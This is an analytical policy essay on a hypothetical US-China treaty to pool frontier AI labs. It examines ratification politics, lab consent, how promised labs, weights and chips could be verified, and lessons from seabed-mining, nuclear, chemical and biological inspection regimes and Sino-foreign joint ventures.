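The final column also illustrates Schelling's point. If the president could decide alone, the possible deals would run from 60 to 80, and the two sides might meet in the middle at 70. With the Senate's and the labs' limits at 65, the middle is 62.5, so the United States keeps 7.5 points of control that it would otherwise have given up. But if either limit fell to 59, no deal would be possible.

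Congress would have to approve the money for compensation, so the deal would also need the consent of the House of Representatives, and a payment of hundreds of billions of dollars to AI investors would be unpopular. Beijing could bear some of the cost by letting American AI companies sell more in China, but Chinese companies might object to the competition.

### If Washington signs at 60 anyway

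Suppose the president signs at 60 without offering compensation or safeguards. If he submits the agreement as a treaty, the Senate rejects it. Beijing then loses little but time, provided it has not yet handed anything over.

The president could avoid the two-thirds vote in the Senate by making an executive agreement. The labs would still accept only 40 points. They might transfer that much and go to court over the other 20, while some of their researchers left. Beijing would then be in a project it considered worse than no deal. It could withdraw, but by then American engineers might have studied DeepSeek's unpublished methods.

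The president would not have cheated, since he meant to deliver all 60 points, but Beijing would have lost as much as if he had cheated.

Smaller steps could limit the loss. If each side gave up control ten points at a time, with China going first, Beijing would have given up only ten points more than the American labs when they stopped at 40. Model weights are harder to hand over in stages, because part of a model may be useless and no one can reliably take back a complete copy.

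The Bonn agreement had no such staging. West Germany and Japan carried out their promises more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, and he still kept his. But the three countries were allies who expected to keep dealing with one another, and none had handed over technology that another might use against it.

### The seabed miners who had to share their technology

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea tried to make private companies share advanced technology with an international body. It set up the International Seabed Authority to issue contracts for mining nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese on the deep ocean floor, and gave the Authority its own mining company, the Enterprise.

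A private company that wanted a contract had to propose two sites of equal estimated value. The Authority would reserve one for the Enterprise or a developing country. This gave the Enterprise somewhere to mine but no mining equipment. The technology belonged to a few groups of Western and Japanese companies, whose American members included Lockheed, Kennecott and US Steel.

The convention therefore imposed a duty on private miners:

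1. Each contractor had to promise to make its mining technology available to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms".
2. The Enterprise could invoke the promise if it could not find equally good technology on the open market.
3. If the technology belonged to someone else, the contractor had to obtain the owner's written assurance that the Enterprise could have it too. Without that assurance, the contractor could not use it.
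4. The duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

Developing countries that mined a reserved site could claim the same help. The miners providing it would be paid but could not choose their customer, and an arbitrator could decide whether their terms were fair.

The Reagan administration reviewed the draft in 1981 and asked for major changes. It did not get enough of them, and in April 1982 the United States voted against the convention, which passed by 130 votes to 4 with 17 abstentions. In July, Reagan announced that he would not sign. The forced transfer of private technology was only one of his objections. He also objected to limits on production, America's weak influence over the Authority's decisions, and amendments that could bind the country without its consent. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

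The United States lost little by refusing to sign the Law of the Sea convention. Putnam notes that the Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining. In 1983 Reagan declared that the United States would follow the convention's navigation rules as existing customary law, so the navy could keep those rules without miners having to accept the seabed rules they disliked.

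By the early 1990s the convention was about to take effect with hardly any industrial countries in it, and the Authority needed their money and expertise. After four years of consultations, governments adopted a new agreement in July 1994 that cancelled the duty to transfer technology. The Enterprise would have to buy the technology it needed on the open market or get it through joint ventures. If that failed, the Authority could ask miners and their governments to help, but only in ways that protected intellectual property. The agreement also removed the production limits and offered the United States a guaranteed seat on the Authority's council.

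Germany joined later that year, Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997. The United States signed the new agreement, and President Bill Clinton sent it to the Senate with the convention. The full Senate has never voted on either. Its foreign relations committee approved both in 2004 and 2007, but 34 senators declared their opposition in 2012, the minimum needed to block a treaty. As in the middle column of the table, winning over the companies does not produce a deal if the Senate still refuses.

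The 1994 compromise was easier than a compromise over AI would be. Nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially, and low metal prices had made mining there unattractive, so developing countries gave up a right to technology that they could not yet use profitably. American labs' technology is already worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A clause that made the labs' help voluntary might satisfy their owners, but Beijing would lose most of what it wanted from the treaty.

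### Whether tied hands help

*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) collects case studies that apply the two-level model to subjects from nuclear missiles to human rights. In the concluding chapter, Peter Evans found that leaders seldom deliberately limited their own freedom to make concessions, and seldom gained much when they did.

In one case from the collection, private companies helped stop an agreement. In August 1944, the American and British governments signed a deal on managing the world's oil. Small American producers lobbied against it because they feared it would let officials limit how much they pumped at home. President Franklin Roosevelt withdrew it from the Senate in January 1945, and the Senate never ratified a revised version. The producers had no vote, but the opposition they stirred up left both countries without an agreement and did not win the United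 States better terms.

The two governments did better on air routes, which the same chapter covers. In 1946 they reached a deal in Bermuda that lasted three decades. Washington made it as an executive agreement, so the Senate did not have to ratify it. A president might try the same for a pooled lab, but a lab that the project absorbed would have less reason to cooperate than the airlines, which stayed in business and gained routes.

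Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, argues that leaders usually want looser rather than tighter constraints at home, and can use an international agreement to get them, for example by giving parliament a finished text that it can only accept or reject. He tests the idea on four decisions in European integration, including the founding of the European Monetary System. If he is right, an American president might favour pooling partly because it would give him powers over the labs that Congress had refused to grant, and the labs would have good reason to suspect this.

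Studies of the Cold War also suggest that leaders value their freedom to act. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states avoid tying their hands when they threaten war because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. His evidence concerns military threats rather than treaties that need domestic consent, so it is better evidence of what leaders prefer than of how a Senate vote affects a negotiation.

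Whether leaders like having their hands tied matters less for the labs, because American property law limits the president whatever he prefers. Evidence about existing constraints is more relevant, and it is more favorable to Schelling's argument. Meunier and her co-authors credit the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to institutions that give its negotiators bargaining power. Koenig and Slapin (2004) studied the negotiations over the EU's Amsterdam Treaty and found that moderately divided governments tended to do best, while highly divided ones did poorly. That resembles the example above, where a limit of 65 helps Washington and a limit of 59 leaves it with nothing.

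Later theorists have questioned Putnam's assumption that ratifiers only compare a deal with the status quo. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys assumes that they can also reject an acceptable deal in the hope of a better one. In his mathematical model, the need for ratification then helps negotiators even when the ratifier would prefer any possible deal to none. A lab that would find 65 acceptable might therefore refuse it and wait for more money. But Humphreys also assumes that everyone prefers an agreement now to the same agreement later. A leading lab might prefer to wait if it expected its lead and its price to grow.

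Elections can also make agreement harder. In the model from *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), hard-line politicians have more power to renegotiate after an election because their threats to walk away are credible. This can lead them to reject mutually beneficial deals before the election. A president who seemed too eager to pool the labs might therefore be easier to deal with before an election but have less power to renegotiate afterward.

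Bargaining becomes less predictable when both governments face constraints. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, finds that a tightly constrained negotiator gets a better deal against one whose constraints are low or medium. But the opposite can happen when the two sides lack full information, as Washington and Beijing certainly would.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

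If the American labs stopped at 40, Beijing would have to decide whether the president was unable to make them continue or had told them to stop. Putnam warns that a negotiator might disguise a voluntary defection as an involuntary one. Governments are also bad at understanding each other's politics. At Bonn, even though the countries were allies, their negotiators usually misjudged each other's domestic politics.

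*Double-Edged Diplomacy* also covers an example of such an argument, the American dispute with Japan over computer chips. In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to help foreign companies sell more chips there. A confidential letter mentioned that the American industry expected the foreign share of the Japanese market to exceed 20 per cent within five years. Tokyo said it could encourage private Japanese manufacturers to buy foreign chips but could not guarantee that they would. The Reagan administration lost patience within months. In April 1987 it put 100 per cent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods, partly over foreign companies' chip sales in Japan and partly over cheap Japanese chips in other countries.

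Foreign companies reached the 20 per cent share in late 1992, after a second agreement. This does not settle who was right, because Tokyo may have had more power over its companies than it admitted, or the companies may have needed those years to find suppliers and redesign their products.

Beijing would have some evidence that American labs can refuse their government. Anthropic defied the Pentagon and won in one federal court, and judges' opinions and company filings are public. But the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's newest models in a single evening. Chinese officials, who are used to influencing companies they do not own, might suspect that an American president could do the same.

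A president could make his case more convincing by taking steps that would hurt him if he were bluffing. He could ask Congress for the compensation money, make the shareholders a public offer and publish their reply. He could also bring a lab's founders into the talks. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to explain to the Germans what Congress would accept. Carter wanted Schmidt to believe that the United States could free oil prices by 1981 but not immediately. A founder might similarly persuade Beijing that the labs would accept 62 but not 66, though he would gain from understating how much they would accept.

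Beijing might pretend to doubt a promise that it believed. Putnam points out that a partner who seems unsure whether a deal will survive can demand more in return for taking the risk.

### China's own win-set

Putnam argues that an entrenched dictatorship is less able than a democracy to claim that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal. Its leaders need fewer people's consent, so they have a larger win-set (the range of deals they could get approved at home), and other governments can press them for more concessions. On this view, Beijing could deliver on a wider range of deals than Washington could, but would find it harder to refuse a bad one.

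China's win-set still has limits, because ministries, security agencies, cities and founders can delay or weaken what the leadership has agreed. In an older example of ratification without democracy, Japan's armed forces claimed a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930, under a constitution that gave voters little say over the military.

Suppose China's negotiators would accept 60, but its security ministry fears that American labs will keep their best work outside the project and insists on 70. The range of possible deals, from 60 to 65, disappears. Xi could overrule the ministry, but he might agree with it or not want the argument. Washington would see Chinese negotiators suddenly demand more, with no vote or lawsuit to explain it, and might well take the demand for a bluff.

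The scale also leaves out what China would have to give up. Including that would require a second scale for control over DeepSeek, showing the least Washington would accept and the most China's agencies and founders would concede. Europe would add more win-sets, because all 27 EU members might have to ratify a broad treaty.

The American government might try to win over people inside China directly, as the International Monetary Fund did in Italy when it consulted unions and left-wing leaders about a loan. But Putnam expects foreign pressure to cause a backlash more often when it comes from an adversary, and a Chinese founder whom American officials had courted might find it harder to support the deal.

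### Expertise without authority

Asia Society's roadmap for US-China talks on AI safety gives a different reason why cooperation might fail, an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The bodies that know how to test frontier models usually lack the authority to give orders, which often belongs to bodies without that skill. Leaders could sincerely agree on something that nobody is able to carry out.

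The American testing centre, CAISI, for example, can make recommendations but cannot stop a lab from releasing a model. In April 2026, the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its test results. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has much more influence with the president, but his department has little experience of AI and he has only a small staff for the talks.

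The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, does have staff with both technical knowledge and security clearance, though only for a narrow set of dangers. Since April 2024 it has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

Asia Society also points to the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Generalist diplomats and White House staff led the American side, and the talks did not continue after the change of president. Asia Society attributes this mainly to their lack of technical capacity and authority. But a new administration may drop its predecessor's projects however well staffed they are, and one failure cannot show which cause mattered more. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to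 use nuclear weapons, which suggests leaders can at least agree on a simple principle without expert agencies.

For talks limited to AI safety, Asia Society's explanation fits better than one based on ownership. Sharing test methods or incident warnings does not require anyone to hand over a lab, so shareholders have little to block. The roadmap predicts a gradual mix of technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow agreements, starting with dangers that both sides recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Beijing has greater power over its labs but still lacks an agency able to judge frontier risks, which also supports Asia Society's explanation.

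Pooling would need both those institutions and the labs' consent. Better agencies would not persuade a founder to sell. But in the example, moving the Senate and the labs to 65 would achieve little if neither government could tell whether 60 points of control had changed hands.

The two problems also overlap. Asia Society notes that knowledge of how to build and test frontier models lies mainly with small teams inside the leading labs. A government could give CAISI more money and legal powers, but it would still need those teams to explain their models or leave to work for the government. Many members of these teams own shares in the companies that the treaty would absorb.

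## Checking that a promised lab has really been handed over

A contribution pledge is a government's promise to bring a named lab and its resources into the joint project. The other members would want to know whether everything on the government's list of resources had arrived and whether the list left anything out. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong, while Iraq was trying to make material for a bomb without declaring it.

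### What a pledge would have to list

A lab's name would not be enough, because much of what a lab uses belongs to somebody else or sits on somebody else's computers.

| What the pledge lists | How inspectors could check it | What might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entities: the lab, its parent and its subsidiaries | Company registers | A sister company with the same founder |
| Owners, including anyone with a veto or extra votes | Share registers and company charters | Private side agreements |
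| Key staff | Payroll records and interviews | Researchers on another company's payroll |
| Model weights, and everyone who holds a copy | Running the models and comparing the results | One more copy |
| Research records, including code, data and failed experiments | Repeating some of the experiments | Work that nobody recorded |
| Computing sites, owned and rented | Counting chips and reading electricity meters | Chips rented under another name |
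| Contracts with suppliers, customers and governments | Asking the other party | Secret government work |

A list of every DeepSeek company could be accurate and still omit Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought thousands of AI chips before he set up the lab.

Some copies of a lab's weights are outside the lab for good reasons. Anthropic sells access to Claude through Amazon's and Google's clouds, and the Pentagon has run Claude on systems that Anthropic cannot see into. Microsoft is allowed to use OpenAI's models until 2032. The parties would have to agree which of these holders could keep their copies.

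Nuclear inspectors already work from itemised lists. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses. One would be a confidential inventory of all chips, memory, storage and networking equipment in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such a list, but a pooling treaty could create a body with that power.

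### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. If a declaration lists 12 data centres and inspectors find the stated chips at all 12, it is correct. An unlisted thirteenth data centre would make it incomplete, but inspectors could not discover that by visiting the other 12.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest several ways to check that shared knowledge is genuine. The receiving side could repeat a result, question the people who produced it, or compare it with what its intelligence agencies already know. Checking that nothing has been withheld is much harder, and they think it may sometimes be impossible. A lab could make this easier by confining a type of research to a few sites and a small group of people, and sending everything they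 produced through a system that both sides trusted.

Even so, Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources as verifiable today, because international institutions usually give members enough information to show that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. That information does not show that each member contributed everything it promised. A project with a monopoly on the riskiest AI would also need a ban on such work elsewhere, and they think making rules on data centres verifiable would take years of serious effort.

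They do not examine how to verify financial data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mostly leaves out the ownership of AI companies. So neither study helps much with checking who owns a promised lab.

### How a pledge could fail

The simplest evasion would be to keep a copy of the weights. At one byte per parameter, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The lab could hand over every file while one employee kept a copy on such a drive.

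Owners could also move unpublished research and their best people into a successor firm before the handover. If governments signed the treaty in January and the handover was due in December, the owners would have eleven months to do this. The pledge would need a cut-off date from before the talks became public, and a list of everything that had left the lab since then.

After a handover, a lab's researchers could leave and regroup at a new company, even if nobody had planned it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements. It makes an exception for people who sell their stake in a business, so the project could probably bind the founders but not most of the researchers. Chinese law allows non-compete agreements of up to two years for senior staff and people who know trade secrets, if the employer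 pays them. A treaty clause that kept staff from joining rivals would therefore be easier to enforce in China than in California.

Few verification plans would detect a lab's researchers regrouping elsewhere after a handover. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and found that only two would monitor where researchers work.

A lab could hide computing power by renting it through another company or leaving a data centre off the list. A government could do the same with a military project. The Pentagon can restrict its most secret programmes so tightly that only a few senior members of Congress hear about them. American diplomats might therefore sign an incomplete declaration in good faith. Harry Truman was vice-president for nearly three months, but learned the details of the Manhattan Project only after he became president.

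### What outsiders can see

In the United States, outsiders can learn a great deal about a listed lab. Anthropic must now publish accounts every quarter and promptly report major events to investors. OpenAI has no such duty until it lists, and Alphabet and Meta publish accounts for the whole group, so outsiders learn little about their labs. Listed companies need to report only what matters to investors, so one that spends tens of billions of dollars could easily leave out a secret project that cost $50 million.

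Lawsuits and journalists fill some of the gaps. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon made officials' emails public, and The Intercept sued to obtain military records about the labs. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some lab employees who report catastrophic risks, though hiding a model from a treaty partner might not count as such a risk. Whistleblowers have the least protection on classified projects, where a military evasion would take place, because anyone who revealed one could go to prison.

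China has a public company register, which let journalists name DeepSeek's 31 new investors. Zhipu and MiniMax publish audited accounts because they are listed in Hong Kong. But since 2022 foreign users have lost access to parts of several Chinese business databases. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies, and detained five Chinese employees. A revised law that took effect that July widened the definition of espionage to cover documents and data related to national security. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a hidden data centre would be taking a serious risk.

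Chinese officials can learn more about a company than the public can, because they can question it through its party organisation and do not have to publish the answers. Beijing might therefore know more about DeepSeek than Washington knows about Anthropic, but show its partners much less.

The EU's contribution would be the easiest to check. Every year the European Court of Auditors examines the accounts of EuroHPC JU, which buys Europe's public supercomputers, and the tender documents are public. Inspectors could compare the computing time promised on a machine with that machine's records. They would learn little from public accounts about Mistral, which is not listed on a stock exchange, and nothing about the classified AI supercomputer that the French armed forces have had since 2025.

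### Inability and concealment

Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 researchers do not turn up on the day of the handover. If the lab is American, inspectors can probably find the resignations, and perhaps the new company that hired the researchers, so they would suspect involuntary defection. If the lab is Chinese, inspectors may not be able to find out where the 200 went, and they would wonder whether Beijing had moved them to a military laboratory.

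The American military already runs frontier models on classified networks, which it would not want Chinese inspectors to enter. A government that gave up a commercial lab might keep a military version of its model, and the openness of American courts and stock markets would do little to expose it. Assuming that an American handover is easier to check than a Chinese one is therefore reasonable as a first guess, but it could mislead inspectors in both countries.

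Chinese companies have reasons to hide things from Beijing. Manus moved to Singapore before officials intervened, and a lab can train a model for its own research without registering it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put its central estimate of advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at 140,000. The owners of those chips are unlikely to want to declare them to an inspectorate that includes Americans. A Chinese declaration could therefore be incomplete even if the officials who wrote it were honest.

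Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty. According to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, the IAEA could not verify some of the nuclear material Ukraine had declared, because of conditions outside Ukraine's control during Russia's invasion. The agency found no sign that Ukraine was trying to make a weapon. In Iran, American and Israeli attacks also left material that inspectors could not check. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported in June that Iran had not told the agency how much of its enriched uranium had survived or where it was. Before the conflict, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, not far from weapons grade. In both countries, inspectors have to judge from the government's behaviour why they cannot account for some of the material.

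Baker and colleagues suggest judging a government by whether it reports a company that breaks the rules. The government should normally find out before foreign inspectors do, so it is probably innocent if it reports the violation and may be complicit if it stays silent. This test would work better if both governments had competent inspectors of their own. At present, either might stay silent because it had noticed nothing.

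### What chip and data-centre accounting can establish

Most technical research on verifying AI agreements focuses on chips, because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each nuclear good under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four questions:

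1. Did the chips in declared data centres do the work that their owners reported?
2. Did that work follow the rules?
3. Did those chips do any large-scale work that nobody reported?
4. Does anyone have a large collection of chips that nobody declared?

A cheat would choose whichever violation was hardest to detect. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of catching unreported work in a known data centre but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, the cheat would build a hidden one, and the whole system would be only 30 per cent effective.

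Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence that could answer these questions. The three technical kinds are security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments could start using these three fairly soon, but a determined state could probably get around the technical kinds until researchers solve several open problems.

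Belfield describes a simpler test for known data centres. An auditor can check for unreported training runs, without learning anything about the work itself, by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with such a run.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a short digital fingerprint and a timestamp for all data that enters or leaves a data centre. If inspectors later ask, the owner must show that the work it declared would have produced the same fingerprints. The method helps with the third question, but it cannot find data centres that inspectors don't know about.

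Koopmanschap and Barten tried to estimate how many chips could be hidden, using figures from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. It looked only for large sites, and a fuller search would find more. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

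Satellites can usually pick out a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it needs about 10 megawatts and has unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government would find it difficult to hide a site with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they don't rule it out.

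These methods could show that promised chips had arrived and, once the technology matured, that known data centres were not secretly training a rival model. Inspectors could also track new chips from the factory. All of this would need far more cooperation than Washington and Beijing have shown so far. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) explicitly assume that governments have substantial political will to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

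### Why nobody can prove that no copy remains

Counting chips cannot reveal a stored copy of the weights, because storing it uses no chips. Running the copy would also be hard to detect, because it needs few chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold a two-terabyte model, and a container with 100 could run it comfortably. Inspectors could watch the lab erase every disk it has listed and still miss a copy on an unlisted one.

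Better chips might solve the problem for future models. Baker and colleagues suggest that weights could stay encrypted so that only approved chips could use them. A joint project could encrypt its own models from the start, but this would not protect the weights a lab brought to the project, because those would already have spent months on ordinary computers where someone could have copied them.

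A leftover copy of a model would be less useful than a hidden lab. It would be out of date within months, and 100 chips could serve few users and could not train a frontier successor. Chip accounting would therefore limit the harm from an undetected copy. But a model that is good at breaking into computer systems could be dangerous even if only a small team had it, and it would be most dangerous in the first months after the handover.

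### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

For about twenty years, IAEA inspectors mostly checked declared material at declared sites, one plant at a time. After the Gulf War of 1991 they uncovered Iraq's secret programme, and the IAEA's member states decided that the agency should check for undeclared material too. The agency now looks at each country as a whole. As Krawec explains, analysts compare what the government reports with what inspectors find and with other sources, such as trade data, news reports and scientific papers.

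The change soon had results in North Korea, which declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. In 1993 the agency asked to visit two more sites and, when North Korea refused, reported it to the UN Security Council. Inspectors had shown that the declaration was incomplete but never learned how much plutonium was missing.

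South Africa was the opposite case. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before opening its programme to inspectors in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk admitted this in 1993. Inspectors checked years of operating records from the enrichment plants, interviewed staff and found no sign of missing material. They succeeded largely because the government wanted to convince them.

Nuclear inspectors could also compare a plant's inputs with its outputs and look for a gap, because the uranium fed into a plant limits how much enriched uranium it can produce. AI inspectors would have no equivalent check for copied files, because copying a file uses up nothing.

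In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. By June 2025, 144 states had one in force, according to the IAEA. In 2024, 137 states had both a protocol and a full safeguards agreement. The IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

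To reach these conclusions, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Lawyers have also argued about whether the agency may look for undeclared material in countries without the protocol. The agency's board has repeatedly confirmed that it may, but Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) calls this a revisionist reading that dates from after the Gulf War. A pooling treaty could avoid the argument by explicitly giving inspectors that right.

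The United States and China have never accepted such checks on their nuclear programmes. As recognised nuclear powers, they choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. A pooling treaty would require both to accept more intrusive inspections of their AI labs than either has accepted of its nuclear sites.

### Inspecting private chemical plants

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that some security agreements, such as the chemical weapons treaty, set up institutions to monitor compliance, while others, such as the biological weapons treaty, rely on governments to comply voluntarily. Private industry helped to cause this difference between the two treaties.

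Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, companies that handle certain chemicals above set amounts report them to their government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Before the pandemic, OPCW inspectors made about 240 visits a year to commercial plants, several thousand of which were open to inspection.

American chemical companies supported the convention. Their trade association had spent years helping negotiators design inspections that would protect trade secrets, and hardly any of its members made anything the convention would ban. The convention also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and the association estimated that American companies could lose $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected it. The Senate approved it by 74 to 26.

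Congress added limits of its own. If an American company refuses to let inspectors in, the government must get a search warrant. Samples may not leave the country for testing, and the president may refuse a surprise inspection on grounds of national security. Similar limits in an AI treaty would let the US government keep inspectors out of the places where a secret military project is most likely to be.

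Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. The host could protect its secrets during such a visit by covering equipment and logging off computers, which at a data centre would leave very little to inspect.

Inspections of private plants have worked fairly well, and the worst failures involved governments' own programmes. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later, in England, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces later used sarin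 again. After President Bashar al-Assad fell, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 chemical weapons sites might remain, several times as many as his government had declared.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989.

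In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits to its members' plants. It worried that a visitor might learn how a company grew a valuable strain of bacteria, and that the public might suspect a company of making weapons just because inspectors had visited. PhRMA wanted inspections only where there was strong evidence of a violation.

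On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. He said it would not make cheating easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The protocol's supporters replied that American negotiators had helped to weaken the draft by asking for limits on visits. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspection system.

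The drug industry's objections were only one reason for this, and they helped an American government that had secrets of its own to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy. Officials called the work defensive and legal, but a stricter protocol might have obliged them to declare it. Several other governments, including China's, also wanted changes to the draft.

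For inspectors, AI labs resemble drug companies more than chemical companies. A few cells of a bacterial strain are enough to grow an unlimited supply, just as one copy of a model's weights is enough to make more. In both industries, inspectors would have to examine what a company most wants to keep from its competitors.

Labs that stayed out of the project would probably oppose inspections most strongly. They would have to admit inspectors so that members could be sure nobody was hiding a better model, and they would get nothing in return. A lab that had joined would have less reason to object, because its secrets would already belong to the project and its owners would have been paid.

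## What Sino-foreign joint ventures show

A joint venture is a company that two or more companies own together. Chinese and foreign firms have set up many thousands of them since 1979, so there is plenty of evidence on how partners with different owners and different governments share technology. Partners in these ventures could not give back what they had learned, and partners in a pooled lab would have the same problem.

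### From the 1979 law to the end of the 50 per cent limit

China opened to foreign investors in July 1979 with a Law on Sino-Foreign Equity Joint Ventures. *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer* (Choi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that foreigners had to hold at least 25 per cent of a venture and had no other legal way to invest directly until 1986. The partners divided profits in proportion to their shares. China later allowed contractual ventures too, in which partners could negotiate profits and control separately from their contributions.

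An equity venture had no shareholders' meeting. Its board was the highest authority, and every director present had to agree before the venture could merge, close, or change its articles or capital. A partner with 30 per cent of the shares therefore had the same veto over those decisions as one with 70 per cent. The Foreign Investment Law ended these rules in 2020 and gave existing ventures five years to switch to ordinary company law, under which two thirds of the votes usually settle such questions. The Foreign Investment Law also forbids officials to use administrative means to force anyone to transfer technology, as *The Intellectual Property Protection System of the Foreign Investment Law* (2021) explains.

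Carmaking had stricter rules than most industries. The chief executive of General Motors (GM) first suggested a car venture to Chinese officials in 1978, but GM's board rejected the plan and the company stayed out until 1997. American Motors formed the first such venture in 1983, taking 31 per cent of a company in Beijing after four years of talks. Volkswagen followed in Shanghai in 1984 with 50 per cent, and three Chinese organisations held the other half.

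These early ventures taught their Chinese partners very little. China charged import duty of up to 220 per cent on a finished car, so foreign carmakers could make good money by shipping kits of parts for outdated models for Chinese workers to assemble. In 1994 the government banned kit assembly, told ventures to set up research centres, encouraged them to buy local parts and limited foreign holdings to 50 per cent.

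*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) studies what this policy did for Chinese cars. Bai and colleagues think the government probably chose 50 per cent as a compromise. Half the shares gave the Chinese side a firm say over products and suppliers, while a lower limit on foreign ownership might have led foreign companies to stay away or hold back their newest technology. After 1994, foreign carmakers almost always held exactly half.

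The partners held equal shares but had different kinds of owners. The Chinese partners were always state-owned, so the government kept considerable control over a venture's main decisions. The foreign partner was usually a company that answered mainly to investors.

China removed the limit in stages, for electric cars in 2018, for commercial vehicles in 2020 and for other passenger cars in 2022. Tesla opened a wholly owned factory in Shanghai, and BMW paid €3.7 billion to raise its share of its Chinese venture from 50 to 75 per cent. In other industries, most foreign investors had already chosen to do without a partner when they could. *International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) reports that joint ventures' share of foreign direct investment in China fell from 63 per cent in 1997 to about 21 per cent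 in 2012.

### How much the Chinese side learned

Economists call the exchange of technology for market access "quid pro quo". China openly demanded this exchange until 2001, when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules forbid such demands. Officials then relied on hints and private negotiations, which foreign companies had little reason to complain about in public.

The highest estimate of how much technology moved comes from a model of the world economy by Thomas Holmes, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott. According to Prescott's summary in *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (2015), more than half of the technology that Chinese firms owned in 2010 had come from foreign firms. The economists inferred this share from investment flows rather than counting the technology directly. They estimated how much technology China must have demanded for foreigners to invest as much as they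 did, so the figure depends heavily on their model.

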